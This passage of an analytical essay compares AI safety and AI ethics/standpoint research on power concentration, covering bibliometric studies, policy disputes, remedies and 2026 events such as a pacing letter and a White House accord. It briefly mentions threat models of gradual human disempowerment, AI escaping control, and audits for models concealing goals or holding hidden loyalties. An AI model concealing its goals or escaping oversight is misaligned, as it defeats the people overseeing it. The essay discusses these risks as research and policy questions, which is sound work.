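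Two researchers who never met can also make the same mistake because they read the same book. A method that would support the hypothesis regardless of the facts adds no evidence, even if the researcher using it works in isolation.

All this applies to claims that can be true or false, such as a claim about a causal mechanism. Agreement about which topics to study is weaker evidence, since two groups may choose the same topic because it is fashionable or because funding is available.

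### Do the two communities work together?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often people in AI safety and AI ethics write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords followed by a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

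In this network, 83.1 percent of collaborations joined authors from the same side. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5 percent expected by chance, which Roytburg and Miller estimated by shuffling the labels at random.

They also found that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two sides, and concluded that contact between the fields is fragile. But the figure was still 52.9 percent with shuffled labels, so most of the fragility seems to come from the network's reliance on a few prolific people, not from a split between safety and ethics.

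Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship patterns show social separation but don't rule out an exchange of ideas. Their data suggest some exchange, because about half of the 4,564 authors used keywords from both lists.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares what the two fields write about, using 1,770 ethics papers from two specialist conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, research labs and individual researchers. A computer measured how similar the titles and abstracts were, and one of the two researchers read them all and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk and of remedy.

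Safety and ethics abstracts have grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety abstracts have moved toward ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may account for some of the recent change by making everyone's prose sound similar. Even if the change is real, safety researchers could be finding the same problems on their own or getting them from ethics papers. Their agreement would count as further evidence only if they were finding the problems independently.

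The overlap is also mostly in subjects other than power concentration. The seven shared kinds of risk that the study highlights include opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and poor governance, but not lost labor leverage or state surveillance. The study assigned 843 papers to bias in automated decisions, but only 22 to the algorithmic management and surveillance of workers, 15 to job loss and wage polarization, and 20 to political destabilization and coups.

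Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worry that isolated fields will rediscover each other's ideas without knowing it. That wastes the fields' effort, but someone looking for independent evidence would hope to find real rediscoveries. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention rediscovery as a danger and don't count how often it happens.

A bigger difficulty is that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are much broader than the standpoint and structural-risk programs. For *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva worked with Serena Oduro and used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Of 4,226 ethics papers, 58 were mainly about labor and data work and 27 about surveillance and policing. Of 2,182 safety papers, 27 were mainly about policy, strategy or forecasting, while more than a third were about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Roytburg and Miller therefore mostly measured the separation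 between fairness researchers and interpretability researchers, which is little evidence of whether the few who work on power read one another.

### Shared ancestors

Judging by their citations, Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about the economy, culture and the state mainly on work by economists, political scientists and theorists of cultural evolution, and they do not visibly draw on standpoint theorists. Their closest source to research that starts from marginalized people is probably a book about Indigenous life in cities, which they cite to support the paragraph on Indigenous cultures. They also cite Michael Lipsky, who studied how much discretion police officers, teachers and welfare workers have, including the officials benefit claimants have to deal with.

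An idea can influence people who never cite it, especially when it reaches them through an older source. Kulveit and colleagues base their claim that states look after people because they need them on the work of the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers made concessions to their subjects in return for taxes and soldiers. They also cite the political scientist Margaret Levi on how far governments depend on voluntary compliance. Standpoint theorists inherited a similar idea from Hegel and Marx, who described how the master and the factory owner depend on the people they dominate. These two lines of influence overlap, since Tilly described his own approach in 1978 as strongly pro-Marxian.

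Suppose the shared older theory favors the hypothesis by 2 to 1, and each program's own evidence independently favors it by 1.5 to 1. Each program alone then favors it by 3 to 1 (2 × 1.5), as before. But together they favor it by 4.5 to 1 (2 × 1.5 × 1.5) rather than 9 to 1, because the older theory counts only once.

The two programs' evidence seems largely separate. Safety researchers point to oil states and the expected abilities of AI, while researchers who start from workers' experiences point to content moderation and data labeling. A mistake about Oman's oil state would not affect the findings about workers in Nairobi.

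Some people belong to both programs, so their agreement shouldn't count as convergence between the two. Kasirzadeh set out to join the two literatures when she wrote about accumulative risk, so citing her success as proof that they converged independently would be circular.

### Who wrote about it first?

Publication dates can rule out copying in at least one direction. Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist whose work is closely related to standpoint theory, wrote in 1985 that new technology was making work more precarious and that robotics was putting men out of jobs. Oscar Gandy's *The Panoptic Sort* (1993) described how companies and governments used personal data to sort people by their economic value, and warned that this would further disadvantage poor people. Gandy was a communications scholar rather than a standpoint theorist, but Eubanks continued in a similar direction in 2018.

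On the safety side, Nick Bostrom considered in 2014 what would happen to wages if machines could do all human work. A 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, discussed surveillance. Full theories of how people might lose their influence appeared only in 2025.

People close to standpoint theory raised concerns about labor and surveillance before safety researchers did, and Haraway can't have borrowed from Bostrom. Safety researchers could still have picked up these concerns from her successors. The more specific forecast, that AI could leave institutions needing almost no one, seems to have come from safety researchers.

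Concern about automation and labor predates both programs. In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labor, and said that workers who competed with it would have to accept the conditions of slave labor. Safety researchers often quote Wiener, so he is another possible common source.

Recent agreement is weaker evidence. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* came out a year after the theory of gradual disempowerment, so its author could have known about the theory. The derivation that starts with a woman waiting for her benefit decision is weaker evidence still, because anyone who attempts it now already knows what conclusion it should reach.

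### Could the method have led anywhere?

A critic could go further and say that standpoint theory will yield any agenda its user wants. Many care-home residents died early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Someone could start from their lives, ask why institutions protected them so badly, and move on to pandemic preparedness and then to viruses designed with AI, another of the safety field's main concerns. Someone else could start from the life of a blind man who uses AI to describe his surroundings, and conclude that companies should release more powerful systems sooner.

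This is a serious objection because the researcher chooses the life, the question and the point at which to stop. Suppose she can choose among ten lives, each with a 20 percent chance of leading her to a given subject by accident. The chance that at least one will do so is 89 percent (1 − 0.8^10). If a real connection raises the chance for each life to 50 percent, at least one is almost certain to lead there. One successful derivation, picked from the ten afterward, therefore favors a real connection by only about 1.1 to 1.

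The same success would have favored it by 2.5 to 1 if she had committed to one life beforehand. If she had tried all ten and reported that exactly five led there, the result would have favored it by about 9 to 1, provided the attempts didn't influence one another. Harding's advice to begin again from a different life is therefore sound, as long as the researcher also reports the lives that didn't lead there.

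A defender can point out that the method sometimes fails to reach a safety concern. Starting from marginalized lives didn't lead to concern about the disempowerment of landlords and ministers, or about misaligned AI. This shows that the method isn't infinitely flexible, but the person who builds a derivation usually also decides where it fails.

Safety arguments can also fit opposite outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues allow for good wages in the meantime, so for some years neither rising nor falling wages would count against their theory.

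Silva and Oduro give one example of how to fix a derivation in advance. They start from the work of Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican writer and theorist, rather than from standpoint theory. Wynter argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as representative of all humanity. Silva and Oduro drew three expectations about AI research from this argument and paired each with a result that would contradict it. For example, they expected safety papers to rely on measurements of models, and said they would be wrong if safety papers used evidence from people, deployed systems or audits about as often as ethics papers do.

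All three expectations held. Only 1.1 percent of safety papers included data from human participants, compared with 9.8 percent of ethics papers. Of 254 papers focused on race, 139 appeared at three small ethics conferences, and only 3 described racial harm in safety vocabulary. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race in their abstracts, and none named Black communities.

Their sorting rules put most work on social bias in the ethics category, which they admit makes part of the result true by definition. They therefore added measures that don't depend on the categories, such as the words each abstract uses for the harm. Their predictions were also fairly safe, since someone who had attended these conferences but never read Wynter might have guessed the same. The results are therefore better evidence about the field than about her theory. A phrase like "about as often" also needs to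 be defined numerically before anyone looks at the data.

A similar test of the standpoint method would need researchers who know Harding's work but haven't read the safety literature. They would choose several marginalized groups at random, spend time with them, and publish dated research questions. Judges would then compare the questions with a list of agendas, including some that neither program has taken up. If the questions matched those agendas as well as they matched the safety agenda, the match with safety would not count as evidence.

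An easier version of the test could use old writing, because a researcher working in 1985 could not have adjusted her questions to fit a theory from 2025. The judges would collect what standpoint researchers wrote about computers before 2014 and count both the concerns that match today's safety agendas and those that don't.

### What does a second route add?

If both programs identify the same problems, a safety researcher may wonder why anyone should fund standpoint research as well. One reason is confirmation, but the agreement is only modest evidence because the programs share intellectual roots and the comparison is made in hindsight. A stronger reason is that standpoint research might find problems sooner, describe them in more detail, or correct an assumption.

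In *Bury Your Friends in the Morning, Protest in the Afternoon*, Hay (2025) discusses a strong version of the claim about finding problems sooner. She is responding to a book on disasters by Jordan Pascoe and Mitch Stripling, who treat Octavia Butler's science fiction as a kind of standpoint practice. Butler imagined a country's policies from the position of the people those policies treat as expendable, on the view that what happens to them now will later happen to everyone. In a novel she published in 1998, an authoritarian president uses the slogan "Make America Great Again".

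The match is striking, but Ronald Reagan had used nearly the same slogan in 1980, and nobody keeps track of the novels whose predictions were wrong. Being early isn't much use by itself either. Haraway's essay had been in print for 40 years when Drago and Laine described how AI could take away workers' leverage.

The case for more detail is stronger. Silva and Oduro cite papers that found that filters for toxic language, and some training meant to make models behave well, harm speakers of African American English. A developer who checked only how much toxic text the model produced would count the filter as a success, while people whose ordinary speech it blocks would notice the problem immediately.

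Corrected assumptions may be the most valuable, because correcting one can change what a theory recommends. The Nairobi moderators' case showed that being needed is not enough to protect people. A researcher who started from forecasts of AI's abilities could have kept believing that it was for a long time.

The direct cost of such work needn't be high. At its hourly rate, the Data Workers' Inquiry would have paid its participants about €44,000 to €61,000 in total, excluding training and advisers. But the inquiry took about two years, and very few people work on extreme power concentration through AI. If some of them spent two years on fieldwork, they couldn't use that time to study secret loyalties in AI systems.

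A labor economist could have interviewed the moderators and learned that they were easy to replace without using standpoint theory. The theory is worth using in addition to ordinary methods only if it leads researchers to people the economist wouldn't have thought to interview.

Closer collaboration between the programs, which both mapping studies recommend, involves a further trade-off. Collaborators can correct each other's mistakes, but their agreement is worth less as evidence once they have read each other's drafts. They could keep some of both benefits by writing down their conclusions separately before they meet.

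### Who controls what researchers learn?

So far the benefits have gone mostly to the researchers. Hay asks what marginalized people get from sharing what they know. Her title comes from a queer activist slogan of the AIDS crisis, which continues "dance all night". She argues that drag, ballroom culture and queer bars were forms of resistance as well as pleasure, and that they taught people things about gender, desire and survival that were hard to learn elsewhere.

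When the mainstream took an interest, queer people in many Western countries gained legal protections, marriage rights and better health care. Hay thinks they also lost something, because corporations sponsored Pride parades and removed whatever might upset families, and straight visitors filled the bars and made them less safe for the people who had needed them. She suspects that powerful people rarely listen unless they stand to gain more than the people they are listening to. Asking what "they" can teach "us" also lets "us" decide which lessons count.

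Hay writes about disaster response, but her worry also applies to AI. Suppose warehouse workers tell a researcher that they all slow down slightly in the first hour so that the software never raises their targets. If the researcher publishes this as a finding about resistance to AI management, the company that sells the software can correct for it, and the workers will lose some of their leverage.

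The worry is weaker for other kinds of knowledge. A bar can fill up with the wrong people, and a tactic can stop working once an employer hears of it. But the observation that institutions neglect people they don't need is just as useful to a benefit claimant when safety researchers also know it. Their knowing may even help her if they have more influence over policy than she does. Hay claims only that some knowledge stops being useful when outsiders share it.

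Even then, somebody has to decide what to do about the observation. Silva and Oduro warn that readers might take their results as a reason to absorb research on race into AI safety on the safety field's existing terms. For example, a lab could add a test for dialect bias to its safety checks but still decide alone how much bias to accept. The people who found the problem would have improved the lab's product without gaining any say over it.

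Extraction can also make the evidence worse. People who expect researchers to use their words against them will leave things out, and those may be the things the researcher couldn't have learned elsewhere. Sharing control is therefore partly a way to get better answers. Participants could decide which tactics and identities stay secret, and have a share in the budget and in choosing the next question. A veto over the conclusions would be harder to justify, because outsiders would then see only the agreement that participants had chosen to let through.

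## Do the programs differ in framing or in substance?

People who want AI ethics and AI safety researchers to cooperate often say that the two groups describe one problem in different words. Skeptics reply that the different wording obscures a disagreement about who should have power. There is no agreed way to settle this, but a simple test helps. A difference is one of *substance* if it would change which study is funded next or which policy is supported, and one of *framing* otherwise.

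The test works only when someone has to choose. A foundation with unlimited money could fund every study, so its choices wouldn't show whether the programs differ. Any policy used in the test also has to be specific, because almost everybody supports "accountable AI" in general but not every law proposed to achieve it.

### The case for framing

In 2023, soon after ChatGPT made AI a political subject, some people who feared that AI could cause human extinction argued that they and the critics of present-day AI had the same opponents, however capable AI turns out to be. If language models are "stochastic parrots", a critics' name for programs that string words together without understanding them, then talk of superhuman AI brings a few companies money and influence while people overlook the damage that faulty products do. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is close,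 then the same companies are risking everyone's lives. In both cases, they argued, a few firms impose risks on people who never agreed to them, and the remedy is to slow the firms' research, deflate the hype and put the firms under public control.

This argument passes the test for policies aimed at AI developers, but many of the harms have other sources. For example, no AI company made the Dutch tax authority pursue innocent parents. Gradual disempowerment could also continue even if AI developers behaved well, because it comes from competition among ordinary firms and governments. Alliances may also discourage people from saying things their allies would find strange, although allies can tell them things they didn't know.

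Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made a more modest proposal in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They borrowed the term *incompletely theorized agreement* from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who noticed that people can often agree on a decision without agreeing on the theory behind it. The countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, for example, had very different ideas about where rights come from. Stix and Maas thought that people worried about near-term AI problems and people worried about long-term ones could likewise support some of the same policies.

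A statement organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, shows how broad a group can support the same policy. Its signers want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and the right. Signers could have different reasons, such as a socialist's objection to a corporation owning superintelligence or a computer scientist's concern that nobody could control it.

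Agreements like this tend to break down when somebody has to carry them out. One signer might count a national referendum as public buy-in, while another might want the consent of the communities most likely to be harmed. To settle that disagreement, they would need the theory of consent they had avoided.

### Four disputes

Safety researchers usually describe the victim of AI as humanity, while standpoint researchers name a group, such as benefit claimants. This difference in framing often has no practical effect, because a protection such as requiring officials to give reasons covers everyone. It becomes a difference of substance when there isn't enough money to help everyone. In an invented example, software decides benefit claims for a million people and gets 20,000 of them wrong. A minority of 20,000 people receives 6,000 of the wrong decisions, so its error rate is 30 percent, compared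 with about 1.4 percent for everyone else. The agency can afford either to halve the majority's errors, which prevents 7,000 mistakes, or to cut the minority's error rate to 2 percent, which prevents 5,600. Someone who sees the public as the victim will probably choose the first option, while someone who starts from the minority's lives will choose the second.

The two programs also use different baselines. Kulveit and colleagues measure losses against today's institutions, which they consider fairly aligned with human interests, while a standpoint researcher would ask how far those institutions already fall short. For example, a law that bars a benefit office from replacing its caseworkers with AI succeeds by the first baseline if the state still depends on human staff, but by the second only if the staff treat claimants decently. One researcher would therefore track how quickly offices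 automate, while the other would compare how claimants fare with human and automated decisions. They might even support different policies if claimants fared better with the software.

The dispute over present and future harms has caused the most open hostility. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two coauthors, who rejected the letter. In a reply quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, they wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" are "real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy it. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.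 Both groups wanted to restrain the same companies but supported different policies.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that their followers' hopes for a utopia drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They see people who work on making AGI safe as part of the same project as the people building it. They also make an engineering objection that doesn't depend on this history. They argue that engineers can test a bridge or a drug against a definite purpose, but can't properly test a system meant to do anything, because it has no such purpose. They want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead. A funder who accepted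 this would stop paying for most AGI safety research, so the difference is one of substance.

Safety researchers have a good answer to the historical part. Several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists, yet people who investigate biased software rightly use statistics. An idea's origin is weak evidence about whether AI systems could escape human control. Many people who fear a catastrophe have no attachment to the seven movements. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for instance, argued in 2023 that society should deal with present harms and catastrophic risks together. The engineering objection is stronger, but safety researchers can accept it. If nobody can test such a system, that is a reason to prohibit it, as the signers of the superintelligence statement want to do.

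A person can prioritize future harms without being a longtermist. Suppose a grant could either end an injustice for 10,000 people or reduce the chance of permanent disempowerment from 5 percent to 4.99 percent. With eight billion people alive, the second option spares an expected 800,000 of them, not counting future generations. If the real reduction is a hundred times smaller, the figure falls to 8,000, and the first option is slightly better, assuming the two harms are equally bad for each person. Much of this dispute is therefore about whether anyone can estimate such small reductions. People with the same moral views could disagree about that and so fund different studies.

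The two causes may compete more for money than for public concern. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants worry more about catastrophe without making them worry less about bias or misinformation. The experiments measured people's worries, so they can't show how foundations divide their budgets.

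The last dispute is about who sets the agenda. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argue that technical work alone can't make AI safe, because safety also depends on the institutions and inequalities that surround a system. They don't want any group of experts, least of all technologists alone, to decide which risks count and which values AI should follow. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, was blunter about the British government's AI safety summit that year. In the institute's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited but Meaningful Progress*, she describes a "complete industry capture" of the conversation and warns that rules written on the industry's terms would strengthen the companies they were supposed to restrain.

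Kulveit and colleagues would accept much of what Lazar and Nelson say about method. They think technical alignment isn't enough, and want help from economists, sociologists, anthropologists and others. But everyone they list is a scholar, so their approach could still leave out benefit claimants and data workers.

The test has to cover several rounds of decisions, because a single round can make this dispute look like one of framing when it is one of substance. A committee of engineers and a committee of data workers might each fund the same study this year, which would suggest that it doesn't matter which committee is in charge. But next year the data workers might choose something the engineers would never have considered, and they could fund it only if they controlled the money.

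### Two sets of remedies

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They want to measure the problem, limit the influence of AI systems, strengthen human influence, and learn how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human interests. This last subject, which they call "ecosystem alignment", hardly exists yet as a field.

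The AI Now Institute's 2025 report *Artificial Power* argues that AI concentrates power in a few technology companies, whether or not the technology works well. It treats AGI largely as a myth that serves those companies' interests. Its proposals are in the last chapter, *A Roadmap for Action*.

| Subject | Kulveit and colleagues | AI Now Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Require human oversight of critical decisions and limit AI's autonomy in some fields | Ban certain uses, such as denying health insurance claims, and create a right to override AI decisions |
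| Work | Subsidize human participation in key sectors | Use union contracts, strikes and worker boards to control how employers use AI |
| Ownership | Restrict AI systems' ownership of assets | Keep cloud companies out of the market for AI models, and chip designers from investing in AI developers |
| Money | Tax AI revenue progressively and redistribute it | End or cap tax subsidies for data centers |
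| Politics | Make democratic processes faster and more representative, and develop AI delegates to speak for people | Build local and labor campaigns, and give disadvantaged groups real authority over public AI |
| Research | Study how to align whole societies of people and AI | Fund alternatives to large-scale AI |

As the ownership row shows, Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems will own things, while the AI Now Institute worries about the companies that own AI systems. These concerns call for different laws, because barring an AI system from holding shares would do nothing to the company that built it, and breaking up the company wouldn't stop its successors from delegating decisions to AI.

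The AI Now Institute also gives more practical examples. Nurses in Los Angeles got the University of Southern California's hospitals to commit to not replacing them with AI. At the health care company Kaiser Permanente, nurses stopped the introduction of software that underestimated how sick patients were and how many nurses they needed. In Pennsylvania, a public employees' union negotiated a board of workers to oversee the state's use of generative AI. These examples come from an organization that favors such campaigns, and it acknowledges that very few technology workers belong to a union. Still, they show that workers can sometimes refuse a system while their employer needs them.

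Kulveit and colleagues would probably call most of these gains stopgaps, as they do their own proposed limits on AI. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more a company gains by evading it, and a country that gives up the benefits of AI may lose ground to one that doesn't. The AI Now Institute, in turn, distrusts audits, risk assessments and other procedural safeguards, because they need a capable regulator and have often strengthened the industry. Human oversight can become such a procedure if the overseer only signs forms.

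Even so, the two sets of remedies overlap a good deal:

- Both include a human power to overrule AI in important decisions. The AI Now Institute would also let councils of affected people help decide whether to use a system at all.
- Both would make AI easier to scrutinize. Kulveit and colleagues want outputs that people can understand, and the AI Now Institute wants developers to disclose their training data and submit to independent testing.
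- Both would keep AI out of some roles. The AI Now Institute would ban foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) from military and nuclear uses until they pass traditional safety engineering tests, which many people who fear a takeover would welcome.

Both groups could also support slowing data center construction, though for different reasons. The AI Now Institute wants to stop large new data centers until there are protections for neighbors and for people who pay electricity bills. Safety researchers who want slower AI progress would benefit because developers need the computing power. But if a company met the local objections by building in an empty desert instead, AI would advance as quickly as before.

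### One developer or many?

Some people concerned about safety want only a few closely supervised developers, or even a single international project, to build the most advanced AI. A single project would have no rivals to race against, and governments could guard it more easily. Standpoint researchers and the AI Now Institute generally want to disperse control, which a government can't easily do while also limiting advanced AI to a few developers.

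Safety researchers disagree among themselves on this point. Davidson and colleagues, who worry about coups, want developers to share their best systems. Whether one developer is safer than ten depends on the probabilities, as an invented example shows. Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophic accident, and a lone developer has a 10 percent chance of abusing its power. Suppose also that with ten developers, the chance of abuse falls to 1 percent because rivals can resist. The chance of an accident then rises to about 18 percent (1 − 0.98^10), so one developer is safer, with a total risk of roughly 12 percent compared with 19 percent for ten. If each developer's chance of an accident is only 0.5 percent, ten developers are safer, with a total risk of about 6 percent compared with 10.5 percent for one. A standpoint researcher and a safety researcher who agreed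 on these figures could agree on the policy.

They might still count different things as abuse. A lone developer that served most customers well but sold face recognition to immigration police would not have seized power, so a safety researcher might not include it in the 10 percent.

The AI Now Institute's account of one American attempt is discouraging for anyone who sees a publicly owned project as a compromise. In 2021 a national commission warned about the consolidation of the AI industry and proposed public computing resources for researchers. By the time the National AI Research Resource began its pilot in 2024, it depended partly on credits donated by Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI. The pilot gave more than 300 research teams access to resources they might otherwise have lacked, but it no longer challenged the companies' dominance. The AI Now Institute concludes that public projects built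 on large-scale AI will strengthen the largest companies. It also warns against equating the public interest with the interest of the state, and people vulnerable to state violence have good reason to keep that warning in mind.

Publishing a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, disperses control further, since anyone with suitable computers can then run and modify it. A community group could use the model without depending on a large company, but someone who wanted to attack a hospital could use it too, and nobody could take it back afterward. According to the software developer Willison, Anthropic warned in a statement on open weights that people could use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but said it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

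### Income or refusal?

The two sets of remedies may also conflict over automation. A government could let companies replace workers and then share out the profits, or it could help workers refuse to be replaced. Kulveit and colleagues propose redistribution, even though they worry about people depending on the state. The AI Now Institute puts more emphasis on helping workers refuse automation, though it also wants a strong safety net.

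The earlier bargaining example shows how these remedies compare. Once AI has raised the employer's fallback to 60, the worker with no other option gets 20 out of 100. If the government paid 30 to anyone who turned the job down, her fallback would rise from 0 to 30 and she would get 35. If she could instead veto the use of AI to replace her, the employer's fallback would return to 20 and she would get 40. With both protections she would get 55, more than with either alone.

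The benefit has this effect only if the government pays it to people who refuse work. American states generally deny unemployment benefits to people who quit without a legally accepted reason, and many other countries impose similar penalties. Redistribution on those terms would replace some lost income but leave workers no more able to refuse work.

A veto helps only people with jobs, so the woman waiting for her disability benefit would gain much more from a reliable income. A nurse might prefer the veto, because she values her work and doesn't trust the government to keep paying. Harding's method allows both starting points, so this conflict exists within the standpoint program as well as between the two programs. Safety researchers would add that AI could eventually make strikes harmless to employers, so a right that workers can defend only by striking might not last, whereas an income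 written into a constitution could be harder to remove. Kulveit and colleagues would doubt that a constitution would protect the income, because a state that no longer needed its citizens might ignore it.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter had 1,134 signers at publication, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signers did not ask anyone to stop or pause.

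According to Notebookcheck, the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why a company might welcome outside control of its speed. AI company leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might become necessary, but none could risk slowing down alone.

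The government already had some means of restricting individual models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of another after officials examined its capabilities. The signers wanted a way to slow the whole field at once.

Some supporters wanted more. The safety commentator thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the letter but would have been more explicit about the threat to human survival. He thought it attracted so many signers partly because it asked for groundwork rather than immediate action. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only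 way to prevent a catastrophe.

The critic Scott (2026), writing for Truthout, compares the pacing letter with one published four days earlier, in which 25 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, called for wider use of open-weight models. More than 270 had signed that letter by August 3. Scott argues that the two letters point toward the same future, although they appear to contradict each other because one is about restraint and the other about spreading the technology. Someone concerned about power might agree, because AI companies and their staff wrote or backed both letters, and the people on whom employers and governments use AI wrote neither. Meta signed the letter on open weights, and its chief scientist signed the one on pacing.

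The letter's request for research passes the test of framing fairly well. A standpoint researcher has no obvious reason to oppose better tools for slowing AI development, and might support them because they would give workers time to organize. Safety researchers next need to know how one country could verify that another isn't secretly training a powerful system, but she would probably fund a study of who would control the tools and whether officials would be willing to use them against companies they favored. The federal government's attempt to end the lawsuit over xAI's turbines in Mississippi gives her some reason to ask about favoritism.

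The AI Now Institute hoped that people who build AI would use their position to hold their employers accountable, and the letter, signed by more than a thousand of them, looks like a step in that direction. But an employee takes little risk by signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed. We could learn how much leverage these employees have only by seeing what happened when they asked for something the company didn't want.

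### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to police themselves. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on the subject. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, so several companies that had disagreed about open weights agreed on this.

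The AI Now Institute's criticism of the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 applies closely here. A year later, the companies reported internal tests and other measures, but they couldn't show that any of these had reduced the risk. They had also concentrated on dangers such as biological weapons and largely ignored the exploitation of workers and consumers. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety documentation, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. The AI Now Institute concludes that companies have little incentive to keep such promises without enforceable law.

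Safety researchers could accept this criticism without changing their beliefs about AI. An auditor who depends on the company for his fee has the same reason to overlook a secret loyalty in its software as to overlook unpaid wages at its contractor. The two programs agree that audits should be independent and compulsory, and differ only in how they frame the issue.

The programs differ in substance over what an auditor should examine. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 hours. He could spend them all investigating whether a model conceals its goals or helps people make weapons, or reserve 300 for interviews with data labelers and people whom the model has misjudged. The interviews might reveal problems that no laboratory test would find, but they would leave 30 percent less time to look for a hidden loyalty. Under a voluntary accord, the company can have much influence over how the hours are divided.

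### California's ban on firing by AI alone

In 2026 California banned employers from leaving a decision to fire someone entirely to AI. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, in October 2025. The California Labor Federation sponsored that bill because its members didn't want software to discipline and dismiss people without a human decision. Business groups led by the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it as costly and too broad, and Newsom largely agreed that it would burden companies that used harmless tools.

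Unions did far more than AI safety organizations to put this subject on the state's agenda. In CalMatters' *Fearing AI will take their jobs, California workers plan a long battle*, Kak said that labor had been "at the forefront" of rebalancing power over AI. She planned to pay more attention to state legislatures such as New York's, where lawmakers were also considering a bill similar to one that safety advocates had supported in California. Evidently, a person can follow both kinds of legislation without having to choose between them.

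Kulveit and colleagues recommend human oversight of critical decisions, and losing a job is critical to the worker. They could therefore support the same ban as the unions, but to keep people involved in running the economy rather than to protect workers from arbitrary dismissal. This is close to what Stix and Maas had in mind.

Researchers in both programs would probably also support a stricter ban. If software recommends 100 dismissals and a manager approves all of them in an hour, she has spent an average of 36 seconds on each. A human has formally made every decision, but that hardly helps the workers or anyone who hoped human judgment would restrain the company. The manager needs time, an explanation of the recommendation and the freedom to reject it. The Dutch officials who reviewed childcare claims lacked such an explanation.

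A ban of this kind restricts how a company decides to fire people, but not its reasons. A human manager can still read a report on the cost of AI, consider it carefully, and replace everyone in a call center. Workers who wanted to prevent this would need something more like the Los Angeles nurses' contract. Safety researchers who fear the loss of labor leverage have reason to want such a contract too, but they would also have to consider what happens when a competitor opens a call center with no human workers.
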